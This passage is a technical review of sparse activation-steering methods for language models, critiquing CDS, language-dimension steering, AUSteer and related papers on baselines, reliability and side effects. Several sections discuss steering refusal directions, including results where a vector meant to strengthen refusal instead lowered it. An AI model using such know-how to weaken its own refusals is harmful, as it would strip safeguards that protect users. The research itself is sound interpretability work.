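Unlike the exam experiment, this test included random masks with the same number of dimensions. The random masks had much less effect, and Roh and colleagues concluded that they had found dimensions central to refusal. But a random mask edits different dimensions and usually also makes a shorter edit, so either change could explain the weaker effect.

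A random mask over 13% of the dimensions typically keeps no more than about 36% of a vector's length. The largest dimensions may hold much more. By Roh and colleagues' averages, the 300 largest dimensions would hold about 92% of the squared length of v, or 96% of its length, if the entries of v were proportional to the dimensions' average sizes on high-school biology questions. At the same strength, the CDS edit would then be 2.7 times as long as the edit with a random mask.

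The difference would often be larger, because a few dimensions dominate. About half of all random masks would contain none of the five largest dimensions, and these masks would keep only about a sixth of the vector's length. Such a mask could fail simply because the edit was too weak. These numbers are illustrative. The entries of v may not follow the sizes of the activations, and a refusal vector may be quite different from one built on biology questions.

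Trying higher strengths helps, and the refusal test did cover a range of them. But if a random mask needs a strength three to six times higher, it may run out of range before it reaches the same edit length. A cleaner comparison sets the length directly:

h′ = h + β · (m ⊙ v) / ‖m ⊙ v‖,

where β is the length of the edit and has the same value for every mask. Any remaining difference between the masks would depend on where the edit goes. Raj also divides the edit's length by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, which makes strengths comparable between layers and models.

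Matching lengths is imperfect because the small entries under a random mask have to grow several-fold to reach the same β, which may push ordinary dimensions far outside their normal range. RMSNorm also complicates the comparison, because the same increase matters much less in a dimension that is already large. A better test would compare the masks over a range of edit lengths and record the damage to the text as well as the intended effect.

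A single random mask wouldn't be enough for comparison either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two of the tested strengths, though the intended directions had much larger effects. The paper cautions in its discussion that one random direction can't represent random directions in general.

Random edits may also be too weak a baseline. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared steering vectors with other directions of equal length. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But three directions that had some structure and were not built for the task had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. For CDS, a similar comparison would use the largest dimensions from a different subject. If the law mask raised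 biology scores as much as the biology mask did, the dimensions would be good places to steer but not specific to a subject.

A small part of a steering vector may still produce most of its effect. Gao and colleagues found a part with 15.4% of the vector's squared length that kept 96.3% of the effect on answer letters. They also tested the rest of the vector, length-matched versions of both parts, and ten random controls. However, they chose this part by finding the directions that most affected the scores of the answer letters, without considering activation size. Those directions generally mix many dimensions.

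### Acknowledged limitations and missing replications

Roh and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The first is that dimensions can be polysemantic. They reply that they want readable dimensions with a large effect, not a complete decomposition.

This reply works better for control than for interpretation. A useful edit can combine many dimensions, each with several meanings, because the unwanted effects of one may offset those of another. But then the vector as a whole does the steering, and the individual dimensions aren't separate controls, despite the paper's title, which calls them "control knobs". CDS edits at least 100 dimensions at a time, while Roh and colleagues describe the roles of only about a dozen in Gemma-2-2b-it.

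The second limitation they acknowledge is that a sparse edit may miss subtle variation that depends on context. They argue that large dimensions provide a stable signal and that editing fewer dimensions requires less computation. The saving is negligible, since adding 2,304 numbers takes almost no computation compared with the millions of multiplications in each block. Stability would be a better reason to prefer CDS, but the changes in formal logic from one model to another don't suggest that its results are especially stable. For future work, they propose choosing the dimensions and the strength according to context.

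They also claim that CDS improves one domain without disrupting the model's general capability. The exam experiment doesn't test this, because it measures each subject's vector only on questions from the same subject. The results don't show, for example, whether steering for biology makes the model worse at history.

Roh and colleagues' long paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the code is public. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The results on OLMo, Llama, Qwen and the larger Gemma model come from the same three researchers, who again reported the best setting for each subject.

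## Steering a few dimensions chosen by other rules

CDS edits the dimensions with the largest average activations. If activation size is a good guide to where to steer a model, editing these dimensions should work better than editing the same number chosen another way. Several other methods also edit only a few dimensions, but choose them by comparing examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour.

The rule used to choose dimensions can make a big difference. The table below shows four invented dimensions. The examples are matched in pairs, one wanted and one unwanted. The last column shows how much the right answer's score rises when we add 1 to the dimension.

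| Dimension | Average, wanted | Average, unwanted | Pairs where the wanted example is higher | Effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 115 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.01 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 70% | 0.5 |

Ranking by size puts A first, ranking by the difference between the averages puts B first, and counting pairs puts C first. Multiplying each difference by the effect of adding 1 puts D first, with 0.5 against 0.04 for B and 0.02 for C. The rankings probably overlap more in real models, because a dimension with large values can differ more between two sets of text.

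### Arbitrary parts of a vector

Even a mask whose dimensions are chosen arbitrarily can steer a model. Turner and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions. They added only the first n dimensions of their wedding vector, in index order, and raised n from 0 to 1,600 in steps of 160. For each n, they generated 100 continuations of each of six prompts and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly with n.

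They had expected half a vector not to work at all, since it should point in an extremely different direction. But the cosine similarity between a vector and its masked version is

cos(v, m ⊙ v) = ‖m ⊙ v‖ / ‖v‖,

so a mask that keeps half of the squared length gives a similarity of 0.71, an angle of only 45 degrees. An unrelated direction in 1,600 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.025. A gradual increase is therefore what we should expect from a vector spread over all the dimensions.

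The exception was the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", for which the first 1,120 dimensions produced more wedding words than all 1,600. Turner and colleagues saw this as evidence that the model's wedding feature lines up with the axes. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one of six prompts and because the same result can occur without any such alignment. A later block multiplies each entry of the edit by a weight and adds up the products, some of which will usually be negative. If the products are 3, 2 and −1, the first two entries have a larger total effect than all three.

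*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that, in four models, 51 to 54% of the coordinates of a refusal direction held 95% of its squared length, close to the 55% expected for a random direction. The paper's rotation control rotated the direction but not the activations, so the control's failure shows only that an unrelated direction doesn't work. It doesn't show that the original direction lines up with the axes.

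### Dimensions that change with the language

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (October 2025) chose dimensions by how much their averages differ, in order to make a model write in a particular language without naming it in the prompt. Models trained mostly on English seem to represent other languages in an English-like form in their middle layers and convert to the target language near the end. Between layer 22 of Llama2-13B and its final layer, layer 40, most dimensions changed little and a few changed a lot. The same few stood out when the comparison started from later layers.

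They had two ways of finding a language's dimensions, both of which needed only about 50 sentences:

- In the parallel version, they ran the sentences and their English translations through the model and averaged the final-layer activations for each language. They kept the K dimensions where the two averages differed most.
- In the monolingual version, they used only sentences in the target language. They compared the average at a middle layer with the average at the final layer, and again kept the K largest differences.

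The parallel version picks the largest entries of an ordinary steering vector. The monolingual version comes closer to choosing dimensions by activation size. It uses no English text, and activations generally grow with depth, so a dimension that ends up large in every language could appear on every language's list. Dimensions with massive activations could also be selected, because the model cancels most of their size in its last few layers. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's value is about 2,500, and losing it would change the average over a 30-token sentence by about 80. The paper doesn't mention leaving out the first token.

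To steer, the researchers overwrote the chosen dimensions at a single layer:

h′[i] = α · μ[i] for the chosen dimensions, and h′[i] = h[i] for the rest,

where μ is the target language's average at the final layer. For Llama2-7B, they used layer 19 and α = 0.4. If μ[i] is 10, the dimension becomes 4 on every token the edit touches, whether it was −5 or 3 before. Adding a steering vector would have preserved the difference between those two tokens. Overwriting erases it, along with anything else the dimension encoded about the text.

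The test prompt was an instruction to translate an English sentence into "a target language", without naming the language. Accuracy was the share of outputs that an automatic classifier identified as being in the intended language. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, covered only the outputs in that language. The main score was accuracy multiplied by BLEU.

On Llama2-7B, this score was 13.62 with 50 dimensions, 14.91 with 100 and 15.80 with 400. The first 50 dimensions, about 1.2% of the total, achieved 86% of the score with 400. Adding dimensions raised accuracy but lowered BLEU, so the switch became more reliable but the translation somewhat worse. The researchers used 400 in their other experiments.

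These results show that editing a few dimensions can switch the language, but not that it works better than editing all of them, which the paper doesn't test. The paper compares its method with two that edit neurons inside feed-forward blocks. On Llama2-7B, the monolingual version scored 16.63. The paper's text gives the neuron methods' scores as 7.76 and 15.14, but its table gives 7.56 and 15.80. The table is probably right, since the second method's accuracy of 72.3% times its BLEU of 21.8 is about 15.8. In that case, the monolingual version leads the better neuron method by 0.8 points, not 1.5.

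The dimension method produced the right language much more often (91.1%), but its BLEU was lower, at 18.3. It also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers searched for the best layer and strength for their own method but ran the neuron methods with their published settings. On Llama2-13B, the lead was larger, with the parallel version scoring 17.40 and the better neuron method 14.23.

The dimension method did less well on a question-answering task, where the model had to read an English passage and answer in another language. On Llama2-7B, F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was 20.5 for the monolingual version and 23.3 for the better neuron method. The model scored 51.1 when it answered in English without steering. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the model could no longer copy its answer from the passage.

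The lists overlap more for similar languages. In Llama2-7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 dimensions. French shares 152 with Spanish and 143 with German, but only 88 with Japanese. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39. The extra overlap between similar languages suggests that these dimensions carry information about language. The overlap between French and Japanese is harder to interpret, because the lists come from the monolingual version, which may also pick up dimensions that are large in any language.

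The monolingual and parallel versions agree on 77.6% of dimensions when K is 50, and on 44.6% when K is 400. The agreement at K = 50 is mildly encouraging for choosing dimensions by size, because the monolingual version selects most of the dimensions where two languages differ most without comparing the languages. But the researchers designed the monolingual version so that the middle layer would stand in for English. If it does, the two versions agree because they make nearly the same comparison.

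### Language dimensions against whole-dimension steering

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) made the missing comparison with whole-dimension steering. It tested both versions of the language-dimension method on three models and 12 languages, along with its own method (also called LangFIR) and DiffMean, which adds the full difference between two languages' averages. It tuned each method on 20 sentences and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over the three models.

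| Method | Translation (accuracy × BLEU) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Language dimensions, monolingual | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Language dimensions, parallel | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| DiffMean | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |

DiffMean scored twice as high on translation as the better version of the language-dimension method. Wong and colleagues had a reason to want LangFIR to do well, but no obvious reason to favour DiffMean over the language dimensions. Naming the language worked better on translation than any form of steering.

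The language dimensions may have done badly partly because of the steering strengths used. Wong and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0, but none of the values the original study had settled on, which were 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, depending on the model and version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the monolingual version averaged about 21 in the original study and only 8.8 in the new one over the four languages that both studies tested. The additional languages can't explain that gap, but the different strengths or test sentences might.

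DiffMean adds a vector in all dimensions, while the language-dimension method overwrites values in a few, so the two also differ in both the operation and the number of dimensions. Adding only the 400 largest entries of DiffMean's vector would show how much worse DiffMean works when restricted to a few dimensions, but neither paper reports this test.

LangFIR is sparse in another sense. It uses a sparse autoencoder, and works as follows:

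1. Run sentences in the target language through the model, along with sequences of random tokens.
2. Keep the autoencoder features that are active on nearly all the sentences.
3. Remove those that are also active on nearly all the random sequences.
4. Combine the strongest remaining features into a steering vector, each weighted by its average activation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained after step 3, and one was enough to steer well. But each feature is a direction that generally mixes thousands of dimensions, so LangFIR edits many dimensions even when it uses only one feature.

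Choosing features by activation strength worked well only after step 3 had removed the unspecific ones. Many features that are active on German text, for example, are active on any text, because they respond to things like punctuation. When Wong and colleagues skipped step 3 on Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score fell about 19-fold, even after they retuned the settings.

CDS has no such step, but it is less prone to the problem. LangFIR adds each feature in proportion to its average activation, so without that step a strong but unspecific feature would dominate the vector. CDS adds the difference between two averages, so a dimension that is equally large in both contributes almost nothing.

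### Counting how often a dimension is higher

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, object to ranking dimensions by magnitude because activations tend to grow with depth. If we rank all the dimensions in a model together, those in late layers will come out ahead even if they are no more useful. Their method, AUSteer, replaces magnitude with a count. It needs pairs of examples, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. For each dimension, let

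r₊ = the share of pairs in which its value is higher in the good example,
r₋ = the share in which its value is lower,
s = max(r₊, r₋).

AUSteer ranks the dimensions of all layers by s and edits at most 100 of them. The size of a difference doesn't affect s. A dimension that is higher by 0.1 in 95 of 100 pairs and lower by 0.1 in the other 5 scores 0.95. A dimension that is higher by 10 in 55 pairs and lower by 8 in the other 45 scores 0.55, even though its average difference is about twenty times as large.

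Counting requires many pairs, because with only a few, some useless dimensions will look consistent by chance. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward blocks have 131,072 output dimensions in total. If they were all useless and independent, the highest score would be about 0.82 with 50 pairs, but about 0.57 with 1,000. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs per task, and found that 300 to 500 worked nearly as well.

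AUSteer then multiplies each chosen activation instead of adding a fixed amount:

x′ = x + γx, where γ = α·r₊ if r₊ is larger than r₋, and γ = −α·r₋ otherwise.

With α = 8 and r₊ = 0.9, γ is 7.2, and an activation of 2 becomes 16.4. This scaling preserves the activation's sign when γ is positive. At the strengths Feng and colleagues used, it reverses the sign for dimensions that are lower in the good examples, contrary to their claim that it preserves the sign. With α = 8 and r₋ = 0.9, for example, an activation of 2 becomes −12.4.

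The rule can also push a dimension the wrong way. Suppose a dimension is usually about −1 in good examples and −3 in bad ones. Its value is higher in the good examples, so γ is positive, and an activation of −2 becomes −16.4, well past the bad examples. The push would be large because the best α ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models. Even so, when Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma2-9B-it, multiplying worked better than adding the average difference, with average accuracies of 83.96% and 82.05%.

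AUSteer disregards size when it chooses dimensions, but size still affects its edits because they are multiplicative. With the same γ, a dimension at 5 moves fifty times as far as a dimension at 0.1. The phrase "steering less" in the paper's subtitle refers to the number of activations steered, not to how far they move.

### A single dimension on yes-or-no questions

In the paper's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered 70.52% correctly without steering. Changing only dimension 84 of the 128 dimensions in a single attention head's output raised this to 74.53%. SADI, an earlier method, reached 73.70%. It uses activation differences between good and bad examples to find important attention heads, feed-forward blocks or layers, then applies a mask and scales the edit to the current input.

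Feng and colleagues tried every fourth dimension of that head, 32 in all, and this one did particularly well. On the test set of 3,270 questions, the gain over the unsteered model is about 131 questions, which is too many to explain by picking a lucky result out of 32. The lead over SADI is only about 27 questions, which could be luck.

It's less clear that the model got better at understanding the questions. On an example whose answer was "yes", steering dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. But the edit may favour "yes" whatever the question, much as steering can favour an answer letter. Separate results for questions with "yes" and "no" answers would show whether it does.

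Feng and colleagues explain such results by arguing that each dimension controls its own distribution of output words. As evidence, they increased the steering strength of a dimension to 100,000 and found that the model's output settled into a fixed distribution, which differed between the two dimensions they compared. But RMSNorm makes a fixed distribution almost inevitable, because after such a large edit, later blocks receive nearly the same vector whatever the text is. The distribution at that strength may not reflect what the dimension does at ordinary strengths.

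### Results with at most 100 activations

AUSteer has one version for attention head outputs and another for feed-forward blocks. The table shows average percent accuracy on three sets of commonsense questions and two sets of math problems.

| Model | Unsteered | Whole-dimension steering | SADI | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 58.47 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
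| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21 | 81.11 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.63 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |

Both versions of AUSteer beat whole-dimension steering on all three models. This is better evidence for sparse steering than the exam results for CDS, because Feng and colleagues checked how much their tuning mattered. They first searched for the best strength and number of dimensions for each task, but did not state which questions they used. They then repeated the search with a validation set of only 100 examples. The average on LLaMA2-7B-Chat fell only from 61.34% to 61.03%, which was still higher than SADI's average after a full search.

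AUSteer's advantage may not come from sparsity alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. AUSteer multiplies activations inside attention or feed-forward blocks and can do so across many layers, whereas whole-dimension steering adds one vector to the residual stream.

Feng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of sparsity by letting AUSteer edit more dimensions. On COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions edited, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, which is no better than without steering. They conclude that steering should be limited to a few useful dimensions. But whole-dimension steering changed 4,096 dimensions on the same task and scored 75.2%. The decline may therefore come from multiplying many activations by large factors rather than from steering many dimensions.

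An ablation on Gemma2-9B-it comes closest to testing selection rules directly. It kept AUSteer's editing method and changed only the rule for choosing dimensions.

| Dimensions chosen by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency across pairs | 83.96% |
| Activation difference | 83.12% |
| Chance | 79.08% |

Without steering, the model scored 78.21%, so random dimensions helped only a little, and choosing by difference achieved most of the gain. Choosing by consistency scored only 0.84 points higher than choosing by difference, and an average over these five tests has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, mostly because one of the mathematics sets has only 300 problems. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed.

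Choosing dimensions using data about the task helps, but this experiment did not include choosing by average activation size, so it doesn't show whether size would be a good enough guide. Choosing by size would probably have led to quite different dimensions, since AUSteer's choices for different tasks have very few dimensions in common, while CDS's lists for biology and mathematics are nearly the same at the top. Adding size to this ablation would be a fair test of the Yonsei rule, as long as the comparison ranked dimensions within each layer or corrected for the growth of activations with depth.

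### Choosing by estimated effect

Size, difference and consistency don't measure how a dimension affects the model's output. A dimension can differ reliably between good and bad examples and still have no influence on the answer. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, therefore chose dimensions by their estimated effect on the output. These dimensions, which they call neurons, are single numbers in the outputs of attention heads.

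Their starting score for a neuron is

e = g · (a₊ − a₋),

where a₊ is its average activation when the prompt includes worked examples of the task, a₋ its average without them, and g an estimate of how much the right answer's score rises per unit added to the neuron. This is the calculation that put dimension D first in the invented table. A large activation has no advantage unless it changes between the two kinds of prompt and the answer depends on it.

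The score is only a first guess because it relies on the assumptions that effects are proportional to the size of the edit and that neurons act independently. Ernst and colleagues checked both assumptions on an English-to-French task in Llama 3.2 3B. Even some of the 16 highest-scoring neurons made the right word less likely. When they edited two neurons together, the best strength was different for each. Their method therefore adjusts the set of neurons and each neuron's strength over up to 50 steps, using training examples with known answers.

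The tests covered 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in three models. Editing between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, was typically enough to make a model perform the task without worked examples. These edits outperformed dense vectors built for the same tasks and often matched a prompt with ten worked examples. When only a few neurons were edited, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better than keeping them in one.

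This strongly supports the idea that a very sparse edit can control a model, but it doesn't support choosing dimensions by size. The method also needs correct answers, gradients and an optimisation for each task, while the Yonsei rule needs only text from the subject to choose its dimensions. Some of the improvement over dense vectors may come from that optimisation rather than from sparsity. On AxBench, a benchmark that covers several hundred concepts in open-ended writing, the method needed more neurons to perform as well as other recent steering methods.

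## Reliability and side effects

A steering method can raise a model's average score while lowering the score on many inputs. Suppose an edit raises a behaviour score by 2 on seven inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The average gain is 1.1, but the edit failed on 30% of the inputs. An edit is reliable if it moves behaviour in the intended direction on most inputs. Its side effects are everything else it changes, such as fluency, accuracy on other tasks, or other behaviours.

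Researchers have measured reliability and side effects in much more detail for whole-dimension steering than for CDS, so whole-dimension steering is the baseline a sparse method has to beat.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B toward 36 behaviours, using a dataset of multiple-choice questions for each. Every question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each question, they computed

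m = (score of the matching answer) − (score of the other answer),

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. They then counted the questions on which steering lowered m. Steering raised m on average, but it lowered m on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst, where steering was no more reliable than a coin flip.

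Steering can lower m without changing the answer. If m falls from 3 to 2, for example, the matching answer still scores higher. Even so, a method that moves m in the wrong direction on a third of inputs is hard to rely on.

Braun's group also built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. All seven formats worked about equally well, yet vectors for the same behaviour could be nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. If very different vectors can steer the same behaviour, successful sparse steering is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour in the chosen dimensions.

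A vector's reliability also depends on the number of examples used to build it. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour and format varied so much that differences between formats could not be detected. With 200 to 500, repeated samples gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Roh and colleagues built each exam vector from only 50 questions, so a different set of 50 would probably have given a noticeably different vector. The sampling error in an average is greatest in dimensions with high variance, and the CDS mask probably keeps many of those dimensions.

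### Steering too hard

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) looked at free text instead of multiple-choice answers. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, its coherence and its relevance to the question.

As steering strength increased, the behaviour score rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. This probably explains the later fall in the behaviour score, since a model can't express much of a personality without producing coherent sentences. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before the text became incoherent.

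Results also depended on the kind of behaviour. The table compares average behaviour scores from steering a model with those from telling the same model what to do.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

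Bas and Novak argue that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. If they are right, steering is unlikely to help much with exam questions, since many of them depend on knowledge.

Steered outputs were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, apparently including the strongest edits, so the side effects are probably smaller at a well-chosen strength.

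### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun's group found two signs that help predict whether a steering vector will work. The first is agreement between examples, which they measured by subtracting the activations for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one in each pair, then checking whether these differences pointed the same way as the steering vector. The second is separation, meaning how little the wanted and unwanted activations overlap along the steering vector. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with high agreement and clear separation, and it moved fewer inputs the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

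Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested four measures on six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for wanted and unwanted examples, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances within each group, added up over all dimensions. The correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models. Agreement between examples did almost as well. They defined steerability as how steeply the average behaviour score rises with steering strength, so their result concerns the size of the average effect more than the share of inputs that move the wrong way.

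Bas and Novak, however, found no relationship between separation and success (a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours). Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured separation. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread. They describe it as a difference in activations in one place and in behaviour scores in another. Suppose that for one behaviour the positive and negative examples are 10 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 20 in each set. For another behaviour they are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in each set. The raw difference is five times larger for the first behaviour, but the signal-to-noise ratio is sixteen times larger for the second (4/2 = 2, compared with 100/800 = 0.125).

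The studies also measured different outcomes. The multiple-choice studies recorded small shifts between two fixed answers, which can be detected even when the model can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Bas and Novak scored whole paragraphs, often at steering strengths where the text was no longer coherent. A vector could easily do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that better separation might improve steering while making the text less fluent, but they didn't test this.

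Very large dimensions often have a large variance too, so a mask that keeps them can preserve most of a vector's length but have a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Roh and colleagues don't report this ratio for the CDS mask, a random mask or the full vector, but anyone with the activations could compute it.

For features from sparse autoencoders, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead proposes predicting steerability from how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. The correlation was −0.49 in the condition where it was strongest.

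### Directions that are too sensitive

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, propose that steering vectors misbehave because a small part of them lies along directions to which the model is extremely sensitive. They measured sensitivity by curvature. Let L be the loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. If we move the steering vector a distance t along some direction, the loss changes by roughly

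g·t + ½·λ·t²,

where g is the slope and λ the curvature. A step of 0.1 adds 1.0 to the curvature term when λ is 200, and 0.001 when λ is 0.2. Azizi and colleagues call directions with high curvature sharp and those with low curvature flat. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Build an ordinary steering vector from 20 pairs of examples.
2. Estimate the curvature of L around that vector, averaged over 12 prompts, and find the 15 sharpest directions.
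3. Take the part of the steering vector that lies in those 15 directions and call it the sharp part.
4. Scale the sharp part up to the full vector's length, steer with it on 100 new prompts at ten strengths, and check whether the wanted or the unwanted token is more likely to come first.

The tests covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers in each of three models. Across these 36 combinations, the unwanted token scored higher in 53 to 100% of cases. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 100% at all three layers.

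These rates should be compared with those for random directions, which were 60 to 86% in most combinations. The sharp part exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36. The random rates may be high because of how the measure is defined. As Azizi and colleagues write it, the measure is the wanted token's probability minus the unwanted token's probability after steering, with nothing subtracted for the unsteered model. If a model already prefers the unwanted token, an edit that does nothing counts as a reversal. The results for Llama are still striking, but we can learn little from a rate of 60 or 70%.

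Sensitivity alone doesn't explain why steering would reverse the behaviour on nearly all inputs. The later layers amplify a sharp direction differently on each input, so about half of the inputs should go each way. Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharp directions pick up surface features, such as wording and answer format, that happened to go with the opposite behaviour in the examples. The curvature formula shows which directions are sensitive, but not that they track these features.

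The paper's evidence from generated text is stronger. Subtracting the sharp part from the steering vector removed only 1 to 5% of its squared length, and the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 combinations tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector, meant to strengthen refusal, instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to as low as 36%, while the cleaned one raised it to between 88 and 98%. The keyword count missed many of Mistral's refusals (without steering, it gave a rate of 12%, compared with 52% from an AI judge), but both measures ranked the methods in the same order.

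Steering also made Qwen refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Without steering, Qwen wrongly refused 4% of these requests. The original vector raised this to 16%, and the cleaned vector raised it to 11%.

These experiments don't settle whether outlier dimensions are sharp directions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues found that the 15 sharpest directions overlapped with the 15 highest-variance directions no more than random sets would. This is weak evidence that outlier dimensions aren't sharp, since they often dominate the high-variance directions. RMSNorm also gives some reason to expect low curvature along a dimension that already dominates the vector, because increasing it further hardly changes its normalised value. But the increase also shrinks the normalised values of all the other dimensions, which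 could have a large effect. A direct test would measure curvature along the hundred largest dimensions and a hundred random ones.

### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two by writing the edited vector as

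h′ = β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·w).

Here r is the length of the original activation vector, s is the steering vector rescaled to unit length, and w is a unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine similarity with the steering vector, and β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Rescaling all the activations to the same length made almost no difference to accuracy, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing. The models therefore represent these concepts mainly in the direction of the activation vector.

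The length of the edited vector still affected fluency. With γ at 0.7, which puts the edited vector about 45 degrees from the steering vector, making the edited vector 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Such increases reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and had little effect on the intended behaviour.

RMSNorm removes the length before each block, so the next block receives the same input whatever the vector's length. But when that block adds its output to the residual stream, the same output turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. A longer vector may therefore protect the text by reducing the effect of later blocks' responses to the edit. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector has more room for information about the context.

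The decomposition implies that editing a very large dimension may mostly change the activation vector's length. By Roh and colleagues' averages for high-school biology, dimension 334 would hold roughly 60% of the vector's squared length. For example, a vector of length 100 might have a component of 80 in that dimension and a combined length of 60 in all the others.

| Edit | New length | Turn |
|---|---|---|
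| Add 10 to the large dimension | 108.2 | 3.2° |
| Subtract 10 from the large dimension | 92.2 | 3.7° |
| Add 10 to a dimension at zero | 100.5 | 5.7° |

All three edits have the same length, but the two to the large dimension turn the vector little more than half as far as the third. If the vector's direction encodes concepts, an edit to a very large dimension should have a weaker effect than an equally long edit to other dimensions, and perhaps milder side effects. The edit's sign could matter too, since later blocks can turn a shorter vector further. We shouldn't rely on this too much, because Aparin and Gaintseva scaled all the dimensions together, whereas increasing one dimension also shrinks the others after normalisation.

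They also found that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, which they attribute to Gemma's extra normalisation steps. An edit of fixed length therefore rotates some tokens' activations much further than others in Gemma, the model family used for most of the CDS results.

### Does editing fewer dimensions do less harm?

Editing 100 dimensions can disturb a model more than editing 2,304, because the number of dimensions edited, the length of the edit and the change in the output are different quantities. For example, if a later block computes a score as a weighted sum of the dimensions, the change in the score depends on how much each dimension changes and on its weight.

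| Edit | Dimensions edited | Length of edit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to a dimension with weight 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Add 1 to a dimension with weight 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Add or subtract 0.1 in every dimension, with weights of 0.5 and random signs | 2,304 | 4.8 | about 2.4 |

The shortest edit has the greatest effect, and the longest has none. More generally, rotating the axes can turn an edit to a single dimension into an equivalent edit to all of them. The number of dimensions edited therefore can't determine the side effects on its own.

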